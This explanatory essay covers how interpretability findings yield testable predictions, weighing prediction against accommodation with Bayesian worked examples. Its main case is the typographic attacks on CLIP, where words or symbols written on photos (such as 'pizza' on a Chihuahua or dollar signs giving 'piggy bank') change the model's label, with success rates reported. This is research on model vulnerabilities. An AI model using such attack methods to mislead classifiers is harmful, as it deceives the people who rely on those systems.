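# Interpretations that predicted new model behaviors or attacks before they were tested

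## What does it mean for an interpretation to predict a model's behavior?

In interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers study the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output and try to work out what they represent. Any interpretation has to fit what the researchers have already seen, which is often easy to achieve, but occasionally it also implies something that nobody has checked. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported such a case in CLIP, a system that matches images with text. According to OpenAI, the company that built CLIP, one unit inside it responds to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". If a single unit responds to both a thing and its written name, then showing the camera a piece of paper with the name on it might be enough to make CLIP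 report the thing.

An interpretation is a claim about what a part of a network represents or computes. In machine learning, a "prediction" usually means the network's output, such as a label or the next word. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a scientific prediction, which is a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. Its success or failure counts for or against the theory behind it. When an interpretation predicts a model's behavior, it does so in this scientific sense.

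### What is inside a network

A network turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights fixed during training. It then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negatives with zero, and passes on the new list. Each position in the list is a neuron, and its activation is the number it takes for a particular input.

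A model's output depends on its task. A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A policy network, used to play games or control robots, takes the current state and outputs a probability for each available action. Most current language models are transformers. These also contain attention heads, which carry information from some positions in the input to others.

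A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as stripes or the presence of money. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so researchers also look for features in directions, which are fixed patterns of activation across many neurons. For example, CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated shape. Barez and colleagues treat directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also hold that a feature must be more than detectable, and that changing it should change what the model does.

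### How researchers arrive at an interpretation

The most direct method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate a given neuron most. Researchers call these images dataset examples, and first noticed the Spider-Man neuron through them. In feature visualization, a program instead creates a synthetic picture of whatever activates the neuron most. It does this by adjusting an image's pixels in small steps, each of which raises the neuron's activation. Both methods can mislead because they show extremes, and Goh and colleagues found that some neurons behave quite differently at medium and strong activation.

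To build a probe, a researcher guesses which property a model might represent, collects activations from inputs with and without that property, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. Success on new activations shows little more than that the property can be read from that layer. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which can then be tested by other methods.

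Sparse autoencoders start without a guess. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a much longer list *z*, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training minimizes

‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in *z*),

so the first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few entries. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature. It still lacks a name, and a person or a language model usually supplies one by looking at the inputs that activate it. The names don't always travel well. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a "refusal" feature, which researchers had identified from chat conversations, failed to generalize when the same model read ordinary web text.

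### How they test it

All of these methods only observe the network. To test whether the network uses what they find, researchers perform an intervention, which means deliberately changing some internal values to see how the output changes. For example, a made-up classifier has two labels, "horse" and "zebra", and two neurons in its last layer before the output. One neuron, with activation *c*, responds to a plain brown coat, and the other, with activation *s*, seems to respond to stripes. The logit for "zebra" is 3*s* and the logit for "horse" is 2*c*, so the margin in favor of "zebra" is *D* = 3*s* − 2*c*.

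| Run | *c* | *s* | *D* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra photo | 1 | 3 | 7 | zebra |
| Horse photo | 4 | 0 | −8 | horse |
| Horse photo, *s* copied from the zebra run | 4 | 3 | 1 | zebra |
| Zebra photo, *s* set to zero | 1 | 0 | −2 | horse |
| Zebra photo, *s* set to its average | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | zebra |
| Horse photo, steered with α = 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | horse |
| Horse photo, steered with α = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | zebra |

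The third row is activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from a run on a different input. The patch raised *D* from −8 to 1. *D* is 7 for the other photograph, so this one neuron accounts for 9/15, or 60 percent, of the difference between the two. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the standard illustration for language models, where the inputs are sentences. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the completion changes from "Rome" to "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls a measure like *D* a logit difference and recommends using it, partly because it can reveal components that push the model away from the right answer.

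Copying *s* from the zebra run into the horse run tests whether the neuron is sufficient to produce "zebra", while copying its value from the horse run into the zebra run tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two tests are not symmetric, and people do confuse them.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. In the table, the stripe neuron appears necessary under one of these choices but not the other. The same problem occurs in real networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that scores for a proposed mechanism depend on the type of ablation. An intervention can also put the network into a state that no normal input produces. *reward-lens* (2026) describes this as a limitation of patching, and especially of ablation to zero.

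Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. *v* is often the average activation on inputs with the property minus the average on inputs without it. Here, with one photograph of each animal, the difference is (−3, 3), and the table uses a third of that, (−1, 1). The margin on the horse photo becomes 5α − 8, so the answer should flip once α passes 1.6.

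### Three things an interpretation can predict

The claim that *s* represents stripes has consequences for ordinary, non-adversarial inputs. The classifier should still label a zebra in a zoo enclosure "zebra", and it shouldn't give that label to a brown horse on the savannah. Barez and colleagues describe a simple way to score this sort of prediction. People who have been given the explanation guess the model's behavior on inputs it has not seen before, and the score is their success rate minus that of people who guessed without the explanation. This comparison matters because, as *Pando* (2026) notes, evaluations without controls can reward plausible explanations that don't help anyone predict what the model does.

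The same claim implies a way to make the classifier fail. It should label a horse in a striped blanket "zebra", but not a horse in a spotted blanket. The striped horse would be an adversarial example, an input deliberately designed or altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. The best-known adversarial examples come from a computer search for pixel changes that are too small to notice but change the model's answer. Running this search doesn't require knowing what any neuron represents, so its success is not evidence for an interpretation. An attack does test an interpretation when people use that interpretation to choose what to add to the image. They might paste in a recognizable object or patch to change the answer, which is called a copy/paste attack, or add written words, which is called a typographic attack.

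Finally, the claim implies that raising *s* inside the network will push the answer toward "zebra". This is a prediction about an intervention, and no new photograph is involved.

Any of these can be a novel prediction, meaning a consequence of the interpretation that researchers stated before the test and did not use to form the interpretation. Post-hoc fit is agreement with observations they already knew. For example, the stripe neuron's response to the photographs researchers used to name it is post-hoc fit, regardless of how many photographs they used. Philosophers of science disagree about how much more a novel prediction should count than post-hoc fit.

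An interpretation that succeeds at one kind of prediction may fail at another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The models never saw strings like ")(" in training. These strings satisfy only the counting rule, so a model's judgments of them show which rule it learned. Using only familiar strings, the researchers first searched for attention heads that reliably marked the places where nesting breaks down. The presence of at least one such head usually predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings.

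Then the team ablated the attention patterns, forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. In models with one type of nesting-related head, accuracy under the nesting rule fell, as expected. In models with the other type, it rose, so those heads were more common in models that followed the nesting rule even though they made each model less likely to follow it. On familiar strings the ablation hardly mattered (accuracy dropped by 0.6 percent on average), and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated only weakly, at 0.24. A researcher who had only run ablations on familiar data would have concluded that the heads did very little. The researchers trained hundreds of toy models for this experiment, and it's unclear how one would repeat it on a single large model.

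### When an intervention only repeats the measurement

Suppose that every zebra in the photographs stood in dry grass and no horse did. Then *s* might be a dry-grass neuron. Copying its value into the horse run would still give *D* = 1, because the patch copies the same number, 3, whether the neuron detects stripes or dry grass. A photograph of a horse wearing a striped blanket in a stable would distinguish the two, since it has stripes but no dry grass. Lee and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a neuron in a translation model makes the Spanish article masculine. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Only the first description would mean that the model infers gender from profession, and testing which one is right requires sentences about a female doctor or a man who isn't a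 doctor.

Steering can be even more circular. In the toy example, setting α to 3 changes the horse's activations to (1, 3), the same as the zebra photo's, so the model has to answer "zebra". If a researcher builds a direction by contrasting two sets of inputs, adds it back on similar inputs and sees the same contrast in the outputs, they have learned that later layers use that direction, which no probe could have shown. They have learned much less about whether they named the direction correctly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes a further problem, an "interpretability illusion" identified by Makelov and colleagues, in which patching seems to work but acts through a dormant pathway instead of the intended one.

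Automated searches make this worse, since they try many candidates and keep the ones with the best intervention scores. They usually produce a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly does a given job. A common score for circuits, called faithfulness, measures how well the network keeps its original output when the researcher replaces the values of everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same search method, judging each circuit by how well it matches the intact model's answers on held-out inputs. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, the figure rose to 46 percent when the replacement values were averages, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

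An intervention is a much better test of an interpretation when the interpretation came from a different kind of evidence. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposed groups of attention heads based on which heads become active together, then tested the groups by ablation, with randomly chosen heads for comparison. If a group performs a function, removing it should hurt the model more than removing random heads. One candidate group in the language model OLMoE passed all the statistical checks on the observational data, but the effect of ablating it differed from that of random ablation by more than five standard deviations in the wrong direction. Measuring again which heads were active together could not have revealed this.

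## Why would a successful prediction count for more than a fit made afterwards?

Suppose Annie and Penny study the same neuron in an image classifier, using the same 200 photographs. Annie looks at all 200 and concludes that the neuron detects stripes. Penny reaches the same conclusion after looking at only 100. She then writes down which of the remaining photographs should activate the neuron, checks, and finds that she was right. Both make the same claim based on the same photographs, but many people would trust Penny's more.

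Annie built her hypothesis to fit data she already had, which philosophers call accommodation. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than accommodated evidence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell defended prediction in the 1840s, arguing that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes mostly impressed "the ignorant vulgar". The philosopher Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, reports that he sometimes put the question to a vote in his talks, and that most voters chose prediction but a large minority thought it made no difference.

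Strong predictivists hold that predicting a result is in itself better than fitting a hypothesis to it afterwards. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, finds this mysterious, since it would make a hypothesis more credible simply because of how somebody came up with it. Most defenders of prediction now hold a weaker view, in which a successful prediction indicates something else that supports the hypothesis, for example that nobody adjusted it to fit the data. On this view, researchers who can check for that directly no longer need the prediction.

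### When is a prediction new?

For Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, a prediction was novel if nobody knew the result when the theorist constructed the theory. This standard is easy to apply, but it excludes Einstein's derivation of the drift in Mercury's orbit from general relativity, because astronomers had long known about the unexplained drift. Philosophers often count it as a prediction anyway, because Einstein doesn't seem to have used the drift to build the theory. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore argued for a different standard, now known as use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if everyone already knew about it.

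Critics complained that this makes the strength of the evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking. Worrall later answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it depends on whether the theorist *needed* the data. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but an experimenter can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those fringes support a particular wavelength for someone who already accepts that light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory itself. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory also implies what should happen with a single slit, with nothing left to adjust, so success in that experiment does support the theory.

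Naming a neuron works in much the same way. A researcher who assumes that a neuron detects a single thing can use the photographs that activate it most to work out what that thing is. The photographs are evidence for "stripes" over "spots", but only weak evidence that the neuron detects a single thing.

In practice it's hard to know which observations a researcher used to form a hypothesis. Someone who has spent weeks with a model has seen a lot of its behavior and may not know which parts shaped her hypothesis. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that dates are much easier to check. If the result did not exist when the researcher wrote down the prediction, she can't have used it.

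### The archer who paints the target afterwards

A popular argument for predictivism compares two archers. One hits a bullseye already painted on a barn, while the other shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. Only the first archer could have missed, and according to the argument, only a prediction tests a theory in the same way.

Lipton thinks this argument confuses the theory with the theorist. Annie ran no risk of embarrassment, because she would have given the neuron a different name if the photographs had been different. But the claim "this neuron detects stripes" would then have been false. Its content is the same whether she thought of it before or after looking.

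Evidence can support a hypothesis that someone built to fit it, although some philosophers have claimed it never can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simple counterexamples. Colin Howson imagines an urn containing an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and estimates the proportion from the draws. The estimate is built to fit the draws, yet they are excellent evidence for it. Deborah Mayo's example is the average of a class's test scores. The average is calculated from the scores, but a wrong average wouldn't fit them. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it, and by that standard the average has passed an extremely severe test.

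### Luck, fudging and overfitting

The better arguments for prediction treat a success as evidence about the person or method that produced it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives an example with two subjects. One watches 99 tosses of a coin, reads back the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. The other predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also with heads for toss 100, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would give the first subject about an even chance of being right about the last toss and would be nearly certain that the second is right.

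The second subject probably has some way of knowing how the tosses will land. Her chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if we initially gave her only a one in a trillion chance of having a reliable method, that explanation is now about 6 × 10¹⁷ times more likely than luck. The first subject's success at reading back a list is not evidence that he can predict tosses.

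Maher proves that this effect holds under certain conditions, including that we don't already know how reliable the method is. If we knew that both subjects were guessing, the 99 successes would normally make no difference. The number of people guessing matters too. Among 1,024 people who guess ten tosses at random, we should expect one to get them all right, and she will look impressive to anyone who hasn't heard about the other 1,023. Marc Lange points out that if the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails, we trust both subjects about equally on the last one, because anyone can see the pattern.

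Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who left gaps in his periodic table of 62 elements and described three of the missing elements in detail. Chemists were skeptical until they found the first, gallium. After they found the second, scandium, the Royal Society gave him a medal before anyone had found the third. Two elements added little data to the original 62, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted them. Historians dispute this. Douglas and Magnus note that Mendeleev also made some wrong predictions, and that his table accommodated so much known chemistry that it's hard to tell which part persuaded people.

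Lipton's own argument is that a researcher who already has the data may fudge a hypothesis to fit it, adding complications perhaps without noticing how contrived the hypothesis has become. For example, a researcher might label a neuron "stripes", then find that it also responds to a keyboard but not to a striped shirt. She changes the label to "repeated high-contrast patterns, except on clothing". The new label might be correct, but she added the exception to fit a result she had already seen, which she couldn't have done when making a prediction. Lipton compares prediction to a double-blind drug trial, in which doctors judge patients more reliably because they don't know who received the drug.

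He also mentions a simpler advantage of prediction. Scientists have to accommodate whatever data they've got, but they can choose which predictions to test, and they have a reason to choose ones that would be especially convincing if true. But this only explains why predictions tend to be better evidence as a group. It doesn't show that any particular observation would have counted for more if someone had predicted it.

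Hitchcock and Sober, who invented Penny and Annie, make the worry about fudging more precise. Data contain noise, and a curve with enough bends can pass through every point while predicting new points badly. This is overfitting. One guard against it is the Akaike score, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − *k*

*k* is the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the first term by more than 1. If Annie uses a score like this to guard against overfitting, her accommodation is respectable. Hitchcock and Sober also see no reason to prefer Penny when she and Annie propose the same theory, as in the case of the stripe neuron. Penny's success matters when we don't know what the theories are or how the women arrived at them, because it suggests that she didn't overfit.

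That condition holds more often than it might seem. Douglas and Magnus argue that the score depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the score itself, and that nobody knows how to count the parameters of theories more complicated than curves. It's not clear, for example, how many adjustable parameters the neuron description "repeated high-contrast patterns, except on clothing" has. They also discuss Paul Churchland's example of a neural network that learns to distinguish rocks from mines by sonar. A network that is too large can memorize its training examples and then fail on new ones. Machine learning researchers guard against this by testing on examples they held back from training, and the same precaution works for a description of a neuron.

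### The case against prediction

John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. In his view, that reason makes the hypothesis more credible, and proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing.

In Howson's version with probabilities, two general theories start out equally plausible, say at 0.2 each. One implies the result directly. The other has a parameter with ten equally plausible settings, only one of which gives the right result, and a scientist chooses that setting after seeing the result. The second theory with that setting had a starting probability of only 0.02. It ends up ten times less probable than its rival only because it started out ten times less probable.

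Robin Collins and David Harker argue that a theory should be judged by how well it explains and unifies the facts. Harker doubts that successful predictions are a better guide to this than, say, the author's reputation. Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists often disagree about whether a theory is simple or explains much, especially when it is new, but can usually agree about whether a prediction came true. They also think prediction guards against several different kinds of error, so no single substitute could replace it. Their reply seems right for interpretability, where researchers rarely know everything that went into an interpretation.

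Dellsén argues that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to existing data, has an advantage over prediction because, all else being equal, we should be more confident that the data are accurate. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to fabricate or distort data to match it, while a scientist still looking for a hypothesis can choose one that fits the data. Dellsén cites a review of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 percent said they knew of colleagues who had.

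Scientists can also deceive themselves. In 1903 René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation that made electric sparks look slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, which did not exist. A researcher who reads a model's outputs to judge whether steering had the effect she predicted could easily make a similar mistake.

Dellsén accepts that his argument has little force for people who gathered the data themselves, or when others could very easily check the data. The second case should cover many experiments on models with public weights. He also accepts that prediction may have its own advantages, and sees no general way to tell whether they outweigh the one he argues for.

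### A worked example

Bayes' theorem helps to separate the timing of the evidence from its strength. Suppose that a researcher gives the stripe interpretation a probability of 0.2. She predicts that the classifier will label a horse in a striped blanket "zebra". She thinks there is a 0.9 chance of this if the interpretation is right and a 0.1 chance if it is wrong. If it happens, the new probability is

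(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that she already has some puzzling photographs and finds a way to reconcile the stripe interpretation with them. She is flexible enough to manage this 95 percent of the time if the interpretation is right and 80 percent of the time if it is wrong. The probability that it is right rises only to 0.19 / 0.83, or about 0.23. The evidence here is that she *found* a fit. The adjusted interpretation is bound to agree with the photographs, so we need to know how often her way of working would have produced such agreement even if the interpretation were wrong.

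The table includes two more cases. In one, she predicts that the classifier will still label an ordinary zebra "zebra". In the other, she finds that the single word "stripes", with no exceptions, fits the neuron's recorded responses to 5,000 very different photographs.

| Evidence | Chance if right | Chance if wrong | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prediction | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.69 |
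| Flexible fit | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Safe prediction | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Demanding fit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 |

The safe prediction counts for far less than the demanding fit, and even slightly less than the flexible one. The ratio determines the result, and the formula doesn't include when she thought of the interpretation. Timing matters only when it changes the chances, as it does if she has had an opportunity to fudge.

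Undisclosed attempts also change these probabilities. Suppose she made ten independent risky predictions and reported only that one had come true. Even if the interpretation were wrong, there would be a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the probability that it is right would rise to just 0.28. Mayo makes the same complaint about a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, because so many comparisons were likely to produce some strong correlations by chance.

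We can also put a number on Dellsén's worry. If the risky prediction had failed, the probability would have fallen to about 0.03. Someone who is only 95 percent sure that the reported success is accurate should take a weighted average,

0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.66,

instead of 0.69. Their confidence in the report would have to fall to about 30 percent before the risky prediction was worth no more than the flexible fit, even if they were certain of the data behind the fit. So in this example, possible fraud matters much less than the difference between a risky test and an easy one.

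### Four questions about a real case

Nobody knows the true likelihoods for a real interpretation, but some facts about a case help in guessing them.

Readers need to know whether a prediction was stated before the test. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers her evidence, adjusts her theory to fit, and then publicly "predicts" the same result. When the result appears again, her readers will overestimate her risk of being wrong. When a paper reports a prediction and its success together, readers have to trust the authors about which came first and how many other predictions they tried.

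A successful prediction is weaker evidence for an interpretation if people could have made it from behavior they had already seen. If users had noticed the classifier labeling striped deckchairs "zebra", someone who had never looked inside it could have guessed what would happen with the blanket. Bode's Law, a formula for the planets' distances from the sun, is a cautionary example. It extended a numerical pattern in the known distances and correctly predicted those of Uranus and the asteroid belt, but it had no mechanism behind it and was badly wrong about Neptune.

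How much a successful prediction counts depends on how likely the result would be if the interpretation were wrong. Some of the alternative interpretations may make the same prediction. If the neuron actually detects any high-contrast edges, the striped blanket will activate it just as strongly. The success then counts against the dry-grass interpretation but doesn't help to decide between stripes and edges. A prediction can also succeed for the wrong reason, as it did with some of the attention heads in the parentheses experiment by Li and colleagues.

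A successful prediction also counts for more if the test could have failed against a fair baseline. For the blanket, a suitable baseline is the same horse in a spotted one. If the spotted blanket produces "zebra" 60 percent of the time, then 0.1 was far too low an estimate of the chance of success if the interpretation is wrong. Using 0.6 instead lowers the new probability from 0.69 to 0.27. Beating a fair baseline by a wide margin is a hard test, so it can partly make up for the lack of a dated prediction. A dated prediction is still weak evidence if it would have come true with any blanket.

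## Did the neurons found in CLIP predict that written words would fool it?

The neurons found in CLIP probably led researchers to some unexpected words that fooled it, rather than to the general idea that writing could. OpenAI presents CLIP as a prime example of a novel prediction, in which its researchers found neurons that respond to written words, realized that writing might therefore fool the model, and showed that it did. The notes on who did what, at the end of the article by Goh and colleagues, suggest a different order. They credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with proposing the attacks once the team knew that CLIP was using text to classify images.

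### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into another list of the same length. CLIP learned from pictures on the internet and the text that accompanied them. Training adjusted both encoders so that a picture's list became more similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to the lists for other captions. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*,

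similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* · *b* multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use CLIP as a classifier. The user puts each label into a template, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers. CLIP then gives the picture the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody has to train CLIP on those labels first.

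Words in the picture can affect the result of this procedure. Reading them probably helped during training, since captions of book covers, shop signs and advertisements often repeat the words on them. But it can also lead to mistakes. Suppose the lists have only two entries, with (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "iPod". A photograph of an apple gives (0.9, 0.1), which has a similarity of 0.99 to "apple" and 0.11 to "iPod". If a label saying "iPod" is stuck on the apple and adds 1.2 to the second entry, the new list is (0.9, 1.3), with a similarity of 0.57 to "apple" and 0.82 to "iPod". CLIP now answers "iPod", even though the evidence for an apple is as strong as before. If a smaller label added only 0.5, "apple" would still have the higher similarity, 0.83 to 0.55.

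This explanation doesn't depend on particular neurons. The attack works as long as the written word and the object itself shift the picture's list in the same direction, whether through one neuron or a thousand.

### From the finance neuron to the piggy bank

Goh and colleagues studied the image encoders of several CLIP models, mainly a mid-sized one called RN50x4. When they say a neuron responds to a word, they mean a word visible in the image, so the text encoder isn't involved. They examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer (a late stage of the image encoder) and judged that 76 percent had a clear meaning. They found that 18 percent responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense, and they couldn't interpret the remaining 6 percent.

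Many of these neurons, which Goh and colleagues call multimodal, respond to the same subject whether it is photographed, drawn or written. A neuron for yellow, for example, also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a neuron in Inception, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. OpenAI compares the CLIP neurons to a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

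CLIP's neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". If a classifier relies heavily on this neuron for the label "piggy bank", then anything that activates it, including dollar signs on a picture of something else, should push the classifier toward that label. There was some reason to expect such reliance. Goh and colleagues had used CLIP's neurons to build a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Each label depended on only three neurons on average, yet the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses 56.4 percent of the time. This suggested that dollar signs on a photograph of a dog might produce the label "piggy bank", and OpenAI reported that they did.

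Goh and colleagues present the general attack, which uses handwritten names, as another consequence of the same observation. They mislabeled several common objects, and this often changed CLIP's classification.

### The test on 1,000 photographs

Labeling objects by hand is slow, so the team automated the attack. They wrote chosen text on each photograph eight times, always in the same font and the same arbitrary positions. For a photograph of a Chihuahua, CLIP's top answer was "Chihuahua" at 17.5 percent. After they added the word "pizza", the top answer became "pizza" at 83.7 percent, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 percent.

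Goh and colleagues measured how often this works on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a linear probe on CLIP's activations. The probe labeled 74.2 percent of the photographs correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if it made the target label the top answer, and photographs that already had that label didn't count.

| Text on the photograph | Target label | Origin of the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
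|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | search of label names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of text. They found "shark", "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library" by searching all the ImageNet label names for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves. This brute-force search requires only the ability to run CLIP and read its answers.

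The success rates don show which method works better. The search kept only names that worked, so its rate doesn't show how often a typical label name would succeed. The article also doesn't say how many texts the team took from neurons and then discarded. But the neurons did lead the team to texts that a search of label names couldn't have found, since neither "meow" nor three dollar signs is a label name.

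These successes are clearly not due to chance. If the writing merely spoiled the photographs, and the errors were spread evenly over the 1,000 labels, each label would come up about 0.1 percent of the time. Even the dollar signs produced the intended label several hundred times more often than that. A harder comparison is with what someone would guess if they knew that CLIP can read but had never looked at its neurons. They would probably think of "trash" for a waste container within seconds, and might well try "meow" for a cat. To get "piggy bank", they would more likely write "piggy bank" or "money" than dollar signs.

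### What the team knew before it tried the attack

According to the author notes, Radford first observed that CLIP was learning to read, Gabriel Goh first discovered multimodal neurons, and Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron. After the team learned that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed typographic attacks as a promising research direction. Chelsea Voss then investigated the attacks and confirmed that they were real. She investigated how the neurons respond to dictionary words written in images only after finishing that work.

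Radford's proposal was a prediction, because nobody had confirmed the attacks yet. But anyone who knew that a model used text to classify images could easily guess that the wrong text might make it classify them wrongly, without knowing about any particular neuron. The notes don't rule out that the neurons helped, since they contain no dates and don't explain how the team learned that CLIP was using text. If somebody noticed it while looking at neurons, then interpretability contributed more to the general attack than the notes suggest.

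In the earlier striped blanket calculation, success raised the probability that the interpretation was right from 0.2 to 0.69 only because success was unlikely if the interpretation was wrong. The interpretation here is that single neurons combine pictures and words and that CLIP's answers depend on them. Someone who already knows that CLIP classifies by text should expect handwriting to fool it even if this interpretation is wrong. If the chance of success is 0.9 whether or not the interpretation is right, success leaves the probability at 0.2.

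The dollar signs are better evidence. Suppose that someone who knows only that CLIP can read gives them a 0.3 chance of often producing "piggy bank". Their success then raises the probability to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. This gain depends on a guess about what people would have expected. Researchers could easily replace the guess with a measurement by asking people who have never seen CLIP's neurons to propose texts for the same labels and comparing the success rates.

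Other findings in the article would have allowed more demanding tests of the neurons. Goh and colleagues could find no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, although it recognized the scripts and activated neurons for the corresponding regions of the world. This implies that the Chinese word for "pizza" should push CLIP toward things associated with China and not toward pizza. Knowing only that CLIP can read, most people would not have predicted that. (The team did derive a few other attacks on CLIP from its neurons.)

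The test also didn't establish that the finance neuron caused the error. It measured only CLIP's answers, and CLIP could have labeled a dog with dollar signs on it a piggy bank through some other mechanism. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress the neuron, repeat the attack and see whether it still works.

### Attacks without looking inside

Within weeks, other people were fooling CLIP without examining its neurons. Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, made their examples by hand and checked CLIP's answers. They call these attacks "white-box" because the model was public, but they treated it as a black box. They had read about the original attacks, so they were replicating them rather than discovering them independently.

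CLIP classified an apple labeled "bee" as a bee with more than 98 percent confidence. The word "beetle" also produced the answer "bee". Large text was more effective than small text, as with the two labels on the apple. On a photograph of a Model T Ford, the word "bike" in small letters lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters changed it. Other failed attacks are harder to explain. When "Granny" was changed to "Grannie", CLIP classified the picture instead of the word, although misspelled words worked on a golf ball. In another example, black letters changed the answer but red letters didn't. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often each variant works.

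Noever and Miller Noever also gave the pictures to ResNeXt, a conventional classifier that can't read. It sometimes mistook parts of the lettering for objects such as sunglasses, but with low confidence. This result is consistent with a claim by Goh and colleagues that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, but equally consistent with the simpler idea that they work only on models that can read.

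### Removing the parts that read

Later researchers did intervene inside CLIP, though on a vision transformer, a different kind of image encoder from the one Goh and colleagues studied most closely. This kind of encoder cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers and supplies the list that CLIP compares with the labels. A word in the picture can change CLIP's answer only if information about it reaches the class token.

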